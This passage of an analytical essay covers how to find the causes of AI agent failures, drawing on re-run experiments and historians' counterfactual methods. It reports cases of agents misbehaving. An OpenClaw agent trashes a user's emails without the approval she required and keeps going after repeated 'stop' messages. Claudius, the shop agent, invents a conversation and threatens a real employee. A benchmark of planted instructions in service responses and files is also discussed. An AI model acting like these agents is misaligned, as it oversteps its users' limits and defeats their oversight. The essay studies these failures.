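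The make-up of a benchmark can also create a false pattern in the causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which someone had planted harmful instructions for the agent to find. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, the instructions came in a response from an online service, and in the rest they mostly came from local files. Services delivered the instructions in nearly the same share of the tasks, 225 of the 266 pairs that the researchers could classify (84.6%), so the 84.9% is not evidence that services are the greater danger.

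After adjusting for the type of behaviour and attack, they estimated that the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for services as for files, with a 95% range from 0.63 to 2.02, so either route could be more dangerous. They could establish when the agent first encountered the instructions in 97% of service cases but only 69% of file cases, which was below the standard they had set.

An owner could make the same mistake with a year of purchasing logs. Finding that 85% of the unapproved payments followed an email from a supplier would mean little if 85% of all payments did too. The owner needs to compare failed runs with successful ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp mention an earlier study that sorted agent failures into 14 types and found that one of them, failing to check work properly, was also frequent in successful runs.

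### What annotators are asked to find

Pairs of LongRCA annotators chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Agreement was much higher for *CUADebug* (2026), where two annotators marked 204 failed runs by agents operating a computer and chose the same step in 85.8% of them before any discussion. Most of those runs had a limit of 50 steps. Agreement was also high in *Verifying the Verifiers*, at 0.929 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but those annotators were sorting failures into types, such as a defective task or an error by the agent.

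Part of the difficulty in long runs lies in the question. Who&When defines the cause as the earliest decisive error:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t would have made the run succeed

This is a counterfactual, and annotators almost never test it. Yeh and colleagues point out that an annotator has no ideal replacement for the step and cannot regenerate the rest of the run. According to a description quoted by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, one automated judge uses the same definition but "does not execute" the counterfactual and reasons from the log instead.

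The definition is also unclear when the agent's choices involve chance, because it doesn't specify how often the corrected run has to succeed.

Other benchmarks define the cause differently. In LongRCA, it is the earliest decisive error that nobody repaired. Zhang and colleagues report that a third benchmark, TraceElephant, defines it as the point when failure became inevitable. In the invented case, the three definitions could point to three different days. If the agent had answered the owner's remark on day 2 by asking what counted as a "little thing", it might never have made the payment it decided on in day 6. The earliest unrepaired error might be the $620 payment on day 3 or the summary on day 4. The later payment wasn't inevitable until the agent decided to make it, since 10% of the re-runs from just after the supplier's demand avoided it.

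Some of the definitions also limit who can be at fault. In LongRCA, the responsible party has to be one of the roles in the agents' workflow, and ReCast covers only steps that a model took. A method that uses either definition can't identify the owner's remark as the cause, however much it affected the run.

### Testing the labels by re-running

In a study by Shen and colleagues, four language models, including the recent GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, read the transcripts of 47 failed coding runs and marked the first mistake in each. The researchers then used re-runs to compare the agent's chance of success just before and just after each marked step. The chance didn't fall at 64 of the 95 steps they tested, and it fell by 20 percentage points or more at only four.

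The largest drop in success rate usually came when the agent adopted a wrong diagnosis, often while doing something that looked harmless. In one run, a file search at step 6 drew the agent's attention to the wrong part of the program, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Only 6% of the decisive steps were edits to the code, but 31% of the models' labels pointed to edits, where the wrong idea became visible. Of the 162 labels, 43 pointed to steps after the run was already lost.

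Some of the "no drop" results may be wrong, because most of these comparisons used only 16 re-runs on each side. With so few re-runs, a real drop from 40% to 30% would look like no drop about a third of the time. The agent may also have made a mistake at a step that shows no drop. If it nearly always makes that mistake there, the odds would hardly change, however much the mistake mattered.

Only 7 of the 188 answers named the decisive step. This comparison sounds the most damaging, but it is also the least certain. The researchers' own procedure found the exact step in only 28% of simulated tests, and in 30 of the 47 runs the chance of success declined gradually, so asking for one step made little sense in those runs.

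As a further check, Shen and colleagues mixed in ten transcripts of successful runs without telling the readers. Each GPT-6 model marked a mistake in eight of them, GPT-5.5 in four and o3 in three. A human annotator and Claude Opus 5.5, who read a subset of 40 runs laid out as plain pages, were more careful. The human marked a mistake in one of the ten successful runs and Claude in none. Even so, the chance of success didn't fall at 5 of the 10 steps tested from the human's labels, or at 9 of the 12 tested from Claude's.

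### Hindsight in human readers

Like these annotators, people who read about past events already know how things ended. In a 1975 study of *hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read an account of a nineteenth-century war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told different groups that it had ended in different ways, then asked how likely each ending had been. People rated whichever ending they had been given as more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. The ending they were given also changed which facts in the account they considered relevant.

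The second effect is more worrying for anyone reading a log, because they may not notice that knowing the ending has changed which messages seem important.

Hindsight usually makes the past look inevitable, but the way someone asks a question can make it look less so. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Philip Tetlock and Richard Ned Lebow asked experts to estimate how likely a peaceful ending and a more violent one had been at successive points in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Some experts considered violent endings as a single category. Others first divided them into more specific possibilities, such as fighting within the region or beyond it, with or without nuclear weapons.

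The experts who divided up the possibilities thought violence had been more likely, and their estimates for peace and violence added up to more than 100%. The crisis could therefore seem either almost certain to end peacefully or dangerously uncertain, depending on how the researchers had divided the question. Experts who preferred firm, simple explanations were less affected, but they also tended to dismiss counterfactuals that conflicted with their theories.

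The seller of the purchasing agent might ask a reviewer, "Was the payment bound to happen?" The owner might list ways it could have been avoided, such as a better summary, a skeptical reply to the supplier, or a question to the owner. Listing the alternatives is likely to make the payment look more avoidable, even though the run is the same. A reviewer can guard against this by estimating the chance of payment and of each alternative, and checking that they add up to 100%.

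Other precautions address hindsight directly. AFTraj reveals the run one step at a time, so the reader has to flag a problem before seeing what follows. An investigator could present the purchasing log the same way, stopping before day 6, and include weeks when nothing went wrong. If readers also find a fatal mistake in those weeks, their judgment of the bad week is less reliable.

### Using a reader's answer

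Reading the transcript finds useful candidates more often than guessing. Shen and colleagues measured how much of the total loss in a run's chance of success occurred within one step of the step a model named. It was 16% for the GPT-6 models and 4% for a step chosen at random. But a single suggestion saves few re-runs. In simulations, starting with the step GPT-6.1 Sol named lowered the average number of re-runs only from 276 to 255, because the drop in the chance of success there was usually too small to end the search.

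It is better to ask several readers for a short list each. In Shen and colleagues' test, even the two most similar models from different generations chose the same step in only 21 of 57 transcripts, so a second reader will often suggest a different step. These disagreements show which steps to test. Readers may agree only because they share a habit, which could be why GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer in 52 of the 57 transcripts.

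Readers are also more reliable on questions they can answer from the record. When allowed to run code and tests, the best automated judge in *Verifying the Verifiers* scored about 0.83 on the same scale for types of failure, close to human agreement. For the purchasing agent, a reader can see that the $500 limit is missing from the day 4 summary and that the agent never asked about the $620. Re-runs are needed to find out whether the agent would have asked on day 6 if the limit had been in its context.

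## Arguing the case when the run cannot be repeated

Many runs can't be repeated. The provider may have withdrawn the model, nobody may have saved a snapshot, or the outcome may have depended on what a customer or supplier did that week. The investigator then has to argue about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as historians do about past events. These arguments are weaker evidence than a hundred re-runs, but some are much better than others.

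### Facts and empirical rules

In *The Methodology of the Social Sciences*, Weber says that to claim one event would not have followed without another, a historian needs to know both the facts of the situation and *empirical rules*, especially about how people tend to react in given circumstances. If someone challenges the claim, the historian breaks the situation into parts until a known rule applies to each.

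Weber applied this to Meyer's view that Bismarck's decision led to the war of 1866 between Prussia and Austria. The claim holds if, without the decision, the other conditions of that year would probably have led to a different outcome, such as Austria giving up Venice peacefully and allying with France. Weber expected historians to object that they work by intuition. He agreed that their ideas often arise that way, but said that mathematicians' ideas do too, and mathematicians still have to prove them.

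The rules are usually rough. Reiss's *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* gives two typical ones: people go on behaving as they have before, and they do what they say they will unless they have a good reason not to. Khong's evidence that Hitler might have backed down in 1938 relies on the first rule. The French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, threatened to leave the Munich talks if Hitler meant to destroy Czechoslovakia, and Hitler said he did not. This evidence is weak because he gave up nothing by saying so, and German troops occupied the rest of the country within months.

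An agent's record supplies similar rules, and they can mislead in the same way. In the invented re-runs of the purchasing case, which is also invented, keeping the $500 limit in the summary reduced unapproved payments on day 6 from 90% to 10%. The agent's record would have suggested that keeping the limit made no difference, because the agent had earlier paid $620 without asking while the limit was still in its context. That one payment was a poor guide to the day 6 payment, which was more than six times as large.

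*Everything You Need to Know About Historical Counterfactuals* quotes a stricter procedure from the philosopher Aviezer Tucker. The historian suspends only the evidence that the supposed event never happened, keeps the rest, and asks how likely the rest would be if the event had happened. To suppose that the day 4 summary kept the limit, an investigator would set aside the summary and keep the owner's messages, the supplier's demand and the agent's behaviour in other weeks. This discourages people from changing other facts to suit their argument. But "the rest", taken literally, includes the bank's record of the $4,000 payment, which is more likely if the summary lost the limit than if it kept it. The investigator has to set aside the event's possible consequences too, or the evidence will always fit what actually happened better.

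Virmajoki sorts counterfactual claims by how much they need besides the facts. The last column applies the same scale to the invented case.

| Difficulty | What the claim needs | Historical example | Invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | An obvious rule | An article that comments on an earlier one would not have appeared without it | Without the supplier's demand, the agent would not have paid that amount to that account |
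| Intermediate | A debatable rule, and evidence that it applies here | A scientific idea won acceptance only because its older opponents died | With the limit in its summary, the agent would have asked |
| Difficult | Facts, several debatable rules and philosophical assumptions | Physics would have developed differently without Einstein's theory and Eddington's observation | Without the owner's remark, the agent would never have come to treat the limit as relaxed |

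### Tetlock and Belkin's six criteria

Tetlock and Belkin published a checklist for judging counterfactual arguments in 1996. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) goes through it point by point. The examples here use an invented claim that the agent would have asked before paying if the day 4 summary had kept the limit.

1. *Clarity.* The argument must say exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow, and it should change one cause at a time. "A better summary" is too vague, but "the same summary with one sentence stating the limit" will do.
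2. *Logical consistency.* The rules that connect the change to its result must be compatible with each other and with the change. The owner can't say that this model drops every old instruction when it compacts, and also assume that a restored limit would have survived another compaction on day 5.
3. *Historical consistency.* This is the minimal-rewrite rule, which keeps the change close to what could have happened.
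4. *Theoretical consistency.* The connecting rules should agree with well-established theory. That a model can't follow an instruction it has no access to is about as well established as anything in this field.
5. *Statistical consistency.* The rules should also agree with known frequencies. If similar agents ask only half the time when they can see a limit, the owner can't assume that this one would have asked.
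6. *Projectability.* A rule should imply something that people can check in other cases, to distinguish a real regularity from an accident of one record. If visible limits make this agent ask, it should have asked on other occasions too, and the $620 payment counts against the rule.

Fogel's study of the American economy without railroads had trouble meeting the second criterion. Part of the argument was that Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. The philosopher Jon Elster objected that a theory of innovation implying that cars would have come 50 years earlier ought to imply that railroads would have been invented too.

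Virmajoki thinks the criterion is too strict. Suppose a bacteria culture doubles every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. The growth rule makes it impossible for the third count to be 8,000, but we can still work out that 8,000 bacteria would have become 16,000 an hour later. So the change itself may break the rule, provided the rule holds afterwards. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Elster, because his theory of innovation would also hold after the change, and under it the railroads might have been invented anyway.

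The fourth and fifth criteria are hard to meet in history. Lebow (2000), in *What's So Different About a Counterfactual?*, argues that most of the social sciences have no established laws to appeal to, and that political scientists don't agree on what makes a good theory. Statistics can also be biased. Lebow and Stein found that ideology influenced which cases data sets on military deterrence included and which they counted as Western successes. Investigators of agents also have little theory, but they can produce new statistics by running similar agents.

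### The sceptics and their critics

Some historians reject counterfactuals altogether. E. H. Carr called them "parlour games", and Richard Evans complains that they lack proper evidence and don't distinguish between levels of causation. His second complaint also applies to agents. A single compaction and a company's decision to let agents pay bills unattended are causes at very different levels, and arguing about the first can distract from the second.

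The usual reply is that historians can't talk about causes without using counterfactuals. Lebow points out that Carr himself blamed Stalin for hijacking the Bolshevik Revolution, which implies that socialism would have developed differently without him. The philosopher Johannes Bulhof calls counterfactuals, causes and explanations "three sides of the same strange three-sided coin". Virmajoki adds that a sequence of events explains nothing by itself. The statement that the limit disappeared on day 4 and the agent paid on day 6 becomes an explanation only if we add that the disappearance made a difference to the payment. Evans accepts that historians can explain causes, so he has to accept such claims too.

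This answers Carr well but Evans only partly. It shows that investigators have to make counterfactual claims, but not whether the evidence for any particular claim is good enough.

Maar (2014), in *Possible Uses of Counterfactual Thought Experiments in History*, takes a middle position. He thinks counterfactuals help historians weigh causes against each other, but doubts that they reveal anything historians couldn't have found by other means. He also complains that authors often rank alternative outcomes without saying how.

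One of his examples does give reasons. The historian Giselle Byrnes asked what would have happened if British officials and Maori chiefs had not signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, and considered four outcomes. Continued independence for all the Maori tribes was improbable, because New Zealand's resources would have attracted some colonial power. Economic reports suggested that Britain could not afford an invasion, and there was little sign that France or the United States wanted much of the country. She therefore chose the fourth, in which Britain controlled some areas and Maori the rest, partly because a British officer had proposed something similar in 1837. A reader who disagrees can see which evidence to dispute.

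### Railroads and missiles

How much the evidence can settle depends heavily on the question. Fogel had economic data from the period and economic theories precise enough to calculate with. He also asked about the output of a whole economy, which depends on so many shipments that no single decision matters much. The historian Jay Winter had a similar advantage when he estimated how many British deaths the First World War caused in each age group. Lebow explains that Winter used pre-war life insurance records to project Britain's peacetime death rates, then compared those with the actual rates.

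Lebow and Stein asked a much harder question about the Cuban missile crisis: how would the Soviet Union have responded if the United States had attacked the missile bases? The response might have depended on whether the attack was an air strike that killed several hundred Soviet soldiers or an invasion that killed tens of thousands and overthrew Castro. It would also have depended on America's allies and on pressure within the Soviet leadership. They concluded that nobody can know the answer.

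They had searched archives in four countries and interviewed former officials, but still found no hard evidence of the motives behind some key decisions. Khrushchev had told different officials what each wanted to hear.

The same crisis shows how people can keep believing a plausible counterfactual without evidence for it. According to Lebow, the belief that a firmer Kennedy would have kept the missiles out of Cuba influenced later policy, including the intervention in Vietnam. Evidence that emerged under Gorbachev suggested almost the opposite, that Khrushchev sent the missiles secretly because he overestimated Kennedy's resolve and feared that the American navy would stop the ships.

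Questions about agents can resemble either case. Estimating how often a company's agents would overspend under a different rule is closer to Fogel's problem, because thousands of purchases can supply the data. Working out how one supplier would have replied to a polite request for more time is closer to Lebow and Stein's.

### How confidence falls along a chain

An argument with several steps is less certain than any one of them. Suppose the owner in the invented case argues that the agent would have noticed the limit, that it would then have asked, and that the owner would then have refused. If each step has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of the whole sequence is:

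0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%

A counterfactual argument becomes less likely to hold with each step it needs, because the probabilities of the steps multiply. Three steps at 90% each leave a 73% chance that the whole argument holds, three at 70% leave 34%, and five at 50% leave about 3%. Lebow illustrates this with a deliberately extravagant theory that a longer life for Mozart would have prevented both world wars, through a new artistic style that restrained nationalism.

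The product is the chance that events follow this path. The result may be more likely than that, because other paths can lead to it. The $4,000 would also have stayed in the account if the agent had asked and the owner had been too busy to reply.

Long chains have two other weaknesses. First, the change may remove the situation the argument is about. This weakens the argument that Richard Nixon, who was more hawkish than Kennedy, would have bombed the Cuban missile sites if he had won the 1960 election. He might also have sent American forces to support the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, and if they had overthrown Castro, there would have been no missiles to bomb. Second, later events can cancel the effects of a change. The historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker think that the Spanish Armada could have led to the conquest of England in 1588, but that the English would have thrown off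 Spanish rule fairly soon, under Philip II's weaker successor.

### Summer Yue's inbox

CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* found no public session logs or developer's report on the OpenClaw agent that deleted Yue's emails in February 2026. The evidence is therefore limited to her posts, her screenshots and the product's documentation.

Yue had used the agent on a test inbox for weeks before asking it to "check this inbox too" and telling it to wait for her approval. The screenshot Willison describes shows a command labelled "Nuclear option", for trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on the agent's keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent kept going until she reached her computer.

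Second-hand accounts disagree about some of this. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* says it trashed and archived hundreds of emails, which fits the keep list better. CoClaw says Yue had encouraged the agent to be proactive. Her own words are better evidence, and Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find.

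The first five claims below are about why the agent began deleting without approval, and the last is about why it carried on after Yue objected.

- **If the summary had kept the instruction, the agent would have waited: probable.** This needs three things to be true: a compaction happened, it dropped the instruction, and the agent would otherwise have obeyed. Yue reports the first two, though she may have inferred the second from the deletions. The weeks in the test inbox support the third. So does the experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in which agents rarely deleted anything when the summary kept a similar instruction. At 80–90% for each step, the claim as a whole gets 51–73%.
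- **If Yue had saved the rule in the agent's memory file, it would have waited: probable.** Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* explains that this file survives compaction, while an instruction in the chat may not. The claim is about as strong as the previous one, because both fail if the agent had the rule in its context and ignored it.
- **If the agent had not already been archiving mail in other accounts, it would have waited: possible.** Tom's Hardware reports that it was doing so, and the word "too" in Yue's message fits. The summary could have kept the general job of clearing old mail and lost the exception for this inbox. One of the agent's later commands was to continue "until we clear everything old". But this is a guess about a summary that outsiders haven't seen.
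- **If no "be proactive" instruction had remained, it would have waited: open.** Yue said that she might have missed one and hadn't worked this part out. Until someone finds such an instruction, there is nothing to remove.
- **If the agent had deleted emails in the test inbox, Yue would not have given it the real one that day: well supported.** She said that weeks of success had made her overconfident, and people rarely give more access to a tool that has just failed. This explains why the agent had access to the inbox, but not why it ignored her instruction.
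- **If Yue had sent only the word "stop", the agent would have stopped sooner: well supported.** Readers told her that this command is built into OpenClaw. The release notes for a version numbered 2026.2.24, from OpenClaw (2026), add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the recognised phrases. This suggests that the software had previously passed those two messages to the model as ordinary text. A rule written into software is more dependable than a generalisation about how a model responds, but stopping sooner would not have saved the emails already in the trash.

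The agent's apology is consistent with Yue's explanation. According to The Daily Star, the agent said that it remembered her rule and had violated it. But Yue had just asked about the rule, which put it back in the agent's context, so the reply is no evidence that the agent still had the rule when it began deleting.

The session transcript could settle much of this. OpenClaw's *Compaction* says the software saves each summary there, and OpenClaw's documentation describes the transcript as append-only, so later entries don't overwrite earlier ones. If Yue still has the file, she can check whether the summary included her instruction. If it did, the first two claims lose most of their support. She could also look for notes the agent saved beforehand, since OpenClaw could already run a silent step before compaction to store memories.

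### A shop with a fuller record

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a run of about a month in much more detail. An agent called Claudius, based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, managed a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with help from the company Andon Labs. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic has since retired that model, so outsiders can't repeat the run.

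Claudius lost money, most steeply after it bought a large number of metal cubes to sell for less than it had paid. The craze for cubes began when an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten one. This case is easy to argue because, without that request, the shop would almost certainly not have lost money on cubes. But it would probably still have lost money overall, because Claudius also handed out discount codes, gave away stock, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. The request therefore resembles the two shots in Berlin as Meyer saw them.

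A long record sometimes includes evidence for or against a counterfactual. For example, an employee pointed out to Claudius that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the codes, but was offering them again within days. This is evidence against the claim that Claudius would have stopped offering discounts if anyone had explained the problem.

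Another episode is much harder to explain. On 31 March 2025 Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and threatened to find another supplier when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after noticing that it was April Fools' Day and recording an imaginary meeting in which security staff explained the episode as a joke. Anthropic said that it wasn't clear why the episode began or how it ended. With only one occurrence and no established rule to go on, we can't tell whether Claudius would have recovered on any other date.

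In December 2025 Anthropic reported on a second phase, which used newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and another agent as manager. Most of the loss-making weeks had disappeared. This supports the view that the model and its set-up mattered more than the joke about the cube, but Anthropic changed too many things at once to show which one was responsible.

The same month, Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* described a similar shop in the newspaper's office. The shop lost hundreds of dollars after journalists persuaded the agent to give away its stock. Persistent customers could talk the agent out of its prices there too, so the rule drawn from the first shop also held in another, as the projectability criterion requires.

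### Testing a similar agent

An investigator who can't repeat a run can still test parts of the argument on a similar agent. In Yue's case, this would mean giving an agent similar instructions and a simulated inbox. Existing software makes some of the comparisons fairly easy. *Compaction*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, describes settings for when compaction starts, what extra instructions the summarising model gets, and whether the agent first gets a warning to save important material.

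Four comparisons would be particularly useful:

- A large inbox with and without compaction. In Yue's account, the real inbox was both larger than the test one and the only one to trigger a compaction, so her experience can't separate the two.
- The rule in the chat or in a memory file. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reloads most of its startup material after a compaction but replaces the conversation with a summary, so the difference may be large in other products too.
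- The same request with and without an earlier job of archiving other accounts. If the earlier job makes deletions much more common, the third claim about Yue's agent becomes more than a guess.
- A set of instructions with and without one line telling the agent to be proactive. This would show whether such a line could matter, though not whether Yue had missed one.

The results would serve as better empirical rules in Weber's sense. Suppose each of three steps in an argument has an 80% chance of being correct, and a test raises one of them to 95%. The chance that the whole argument is correct rises from 51% to 61%. But the test also adds a step, because the investigator has to assume that the original agent would have behaved like the one in the test. If that assumption has only an 80% chance of being true, the total falls to 49%, slightly below where it started. A test is therefore most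 useful when it uses the same model and software version as the original run, or when the step it examines was very uncertain.

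## From cause to responsibility

Re-runs or a good argument can show that several interactions helped cause an outcome, but not which of them should bear responsibility for it. In the invented purchasing case, the $4,000 payment depended on the supplier's demand, the lost $500 limit and the agent's access to a bank account. The $620 payment and the owner's thanks made it more likely. Even the degree of responsibility, despite its name, is based only on how many other things would have to change. Choosing among causes requires further principles, and the right choice depends partly on how the answer will be used.

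### Causes that apply to other cases

In *What Is History?*, E. H. Carr imagines a road accident. Jones is driving home from a party after drinking more than usual, in a car with defective brakes. At a blind corner he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. While people at an inquiry discuss the drink, the brakes and the corner, two men interrupt to insist that the real cause was Robinson's smoking, because he would not have been on the road without it.

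Carr accepts their logic but sends them away. Drink, bad brakes and blind corners cause other accidents too, so dealing with them could reduce road deaths, but stopping people from smoking could not. Carr calls these shared causes rational. Accidental causes, like the cigarettes, are just as real, but we can't draw lessons from them. The distinction depends on a goal, such as fewer road deaths, and Carr admits that choosing one involves value judgements.

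By this standard, the compaction is worth naming because summaries will drop other instructions in other runs. The supplier's email looks more like Robinson's errand, but that depends on how the investigator describes it. Knowing that this supplier wrote on day 6 doesn't help with future runs, but urgent demands for money from outside the company will happen again, and a company can prepare an agent for them. A road authority would also view Robinson's errand differently if many people crossed at that corner to reach the shop.

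### Abnormal conditions and deliberate acts

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that ordinary thinking about causes follows two principles. The first, as Dray (1986) explains in *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts*, is that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. If a hurricane strikes a place that has never had one, people say the hurricane caused the damage. Where hurricanes are common, they blame the residents for not protecting their houses.

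The second principle gives priority to voluntary human acts. If someone knows that a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens a neighbour's roof, that act is the cause of the collapse. People trace a chain of causes back to such an act but are reluctant to go further back.

In the invented case, 78 of 100 new summaries kept the spending limit, so losing it was somewhat abnormal. If the product instead dropped spending limits 75% of the time, losing one would be expected, and the abnormal thing would be selling an agent that pays bills without protecting its limits. The jump at the compaction would also be smaller. A worse product can therefore make the compaction look less like a turning point while strengthening the case against the developer.

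The second principle matters most if the supplier's demand was a fraud. Most people would then trace the payment back to the fraudster and stop there. If the bill was genuine, the supplier did nothing unusual. The agent's own decision to pay is harder to classify. Hart and Honoré regard an act as less than fully voluntary if the person was under threat or had only one real choice. The agent could have asked the owner, but it no longer had the instruction requiring it to.

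Dray shows that both principles involve value judgements. In one of Hart and Honoré's examples, a peasant blames a famine on drought, because it usually rains and he expects little from his government. The World Food Authority blames the government for not storing food, because droughts happen there often enough to prepare for. Historians disagree in the same way. A. J. P. Taylor considered Hitler's aggression normal for a great power and blamed the Second World War on the other powers' failure to manage Germany. Hugh Trevor-Roper applied the stricter standards of the years after Versailles and blamed Hitler. An investigator who calls a summary or a payment abnormal should therefore say what they are comparing it with.

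### Why people blame the rule-breaker

In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser, people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. An assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message, but there are no pens left. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), people gave an average of 5.2 to the statement that Professor Smith caused the problem, and 2.8 to the same statement about the assistant.

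*Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) argues that when something abnormal happens, people imagine something more normal in its place. So they imagine the professor obeying the rule, but not the assistant leaving a pen she was allowed to take. Hitchcock and Knobe consider this habit useful because the rule-breaker's behavior is usually the best thing to change.

Samland and Waldmann report five experiments that favour another explanation, which is that people may hear "Who caused it?" partly as "Who is accountable for it?" On either explanation, a reviewer who says the agent caused the $4,000 payment may be reacting to the broken rule. The compaction broke no rule unless the developer had promised that summaries would keep spending limits. Such a promise might make reviewers more likely to name the compaction, but it would not change the results of the re-runs.

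In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), about 160 people rated an AI, a human and the AI's developer in one of two conditions. The developer got the highest average rating as a cause, at 70.9, compared with 63.9 for the AI and 62.0 for the human. Ratings of cause and blame differed considerably between the two conditions, but ratings of what would have happened otherwise hardly changed. This suggests that reviewers of an agent's run should treat whether the outcome would have happened otherwise and who is responsible for it as separate questions.

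### Raising a risk and foreseeing it

German civil courts long used von Kries's adequate causation to limit responsibility to harm that an act had made substantially more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives two examples. In the first, someone wrongly blocks a path, and a walker forced to take a more dangerous route along a canal falls in. Blocking the path is an adequate cause of the injury. In the second, someone wrongly delays a passenger, who takes a later plane and dies when it crashes. The passenger would have lived without the delay, but the delay is not an adequate cause of the death because it did not noticeably raise the risk of dying in a crash.

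The comparison assumes a selected set of background causes, as Turner (2005) explains in *The Continued Relevance of Weber's Philosophy of Social Science*. If that set includes a fault in the later plane, delaying the passenger does raise the risk of death.

This matters for re-runs because they start from the complete restored state, including a summary the owner may never have seen. From that state, the outcome probability just after the compaction was 71%. Someone who knew only what the owner knew on day 4 would have estimated a much lower probability. A large jump in probability therefore doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen the payment. Foreseeability is a separate condition for responsibility, and it applies only to people.

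Some lawyers also limit responsibility to the type of harm that made the act risky. The obvious risk in telling an agent to "stop asking about every little thing" is that it will make some small purchases the owner doesn't want. A $4,000 payment to a supplier is arguably a different type of harm. That would count against blaming the owner for making the remark, even if more re-runs showed that the remark had made the payment slightly more likely.

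### Three purposes, three answers

*Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* concludes that the purpose of an inquiry determines whether to look for what made a difference or for what actually caused the outcome. A policy that makes no difference is useless, and probably harmful because it costs something.

Blame often depends more on actually causing an outcome than on making a difference to it. If two hunters independently shoot a third person at the same moment, and either shot would have been fatal, neither hunter made a difference to the death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is intuitively clear that both are responsible.

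For agents, there are at least three purposes to distinguish:

| Purpose | What should bear responsibility | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The interaction whose correction prevents the most recurrences at the least cost | The compaction, and so the method that produced it |
| Training | The agent's own decisions | The decision to pay |
| Accountability | A person or organisation that could have foreseen and prevented the result | The owner, for the remarks to the agent, or the developer, for the design |

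Dray would object to part of this, because he argues that there is no special kind of causal judgement for assigning responsibility. On his view, if two inquiries name different causes for the same event, at least one is mistaken. He is right that changing the purpose of an inquiry can't change what made a difference. But repair also depends on the resources a fix would take, training on which decisions it can affect, and accountability on what people knew. Different answers are therefore compatible as long as each is stated with its purpose.

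### Repair

Suppose that in 1,000 runs the agent makes the $620 payment, the owner thanks it, and a supplier then demands money. At the rates given earlier, about 276 of these runs would end in an unapproved payment. If the summary always kept the limit, about 100 would. If the summary still dropped the limit 22% of the time, but the $620 payment and the thanks had never happened, about 116 would.

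The two repairs prevent nearly the same number of payments, so the better choice is the one that takes less effort. The developer can change the summary method once for every customer, while avoiding the earlier payment and thanks would require every owner to be careful every time. Changing the method could also protect other instructions, such as never to share prices with a competitor.

The bank could prevent all 276 by blocking payments over $500 until the owner approves them. If the owner cares only about payments and the bank offers this block cheaply, the block is the better repair, even though its absence was not an interaction in the run.

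### Training

Training can change only how the model behaves, so developers need to identify which of the agent's decisions to encourage or discourage. Rewarding or penalising a whole run is crude, since a failed run usually contains many sensible steps.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Critical Step Optimization for LLM Agents*, train on steps where a different action could have rescued a failed run. They start with a small model's failed runs. At each step, a stronger model suggests five other actions, and a scoring model rates the original action and the alternatives from 0 to 1. A step becomes a candidate if the original action scores below 0.45 and an alternative scores above 0.65. They then substitute the alternative, let the small model continue to the end, and keep the step only if the new run succeeds.

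Each verified step gives a pair of actions from the same situation s: a⁺, which led to success, and a⁻, which the agent originally took. Training reduces the average of:

loss = −log σ( β × log[π(a⁺|s) ÷ π₀(a⁺|s)] − β × log[π(a⁻|s) ÷ π₀(a⁻|s)] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to an action, and π₀ is the probability that a fixed earlier version gives to it. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the comparison with the earlier version counts. The loss falls as the model favours the successful action over the original one more than the earlier version did.

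Li and colleagues compared the method with several others on 103 research questions from the GAIA benchmark:

| Further training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
| On the model's own successful runs | 34.9% |
| On whole successful runs by a stronger model, compared with whole failures | 38.9% |
| On a scoring model's ratings of every step | 38.9% |
| On steps from successful runs, compared with steps from failures | 44.6% |
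| On verified critical steps | 49.5% |

On a second benchmark, the score rose from 23 to 29. The researchers report that the method needed training signals at only 16% of steps. It performed substantially better than no further training, but it beat the next-best method on GAIA by only about five questions.

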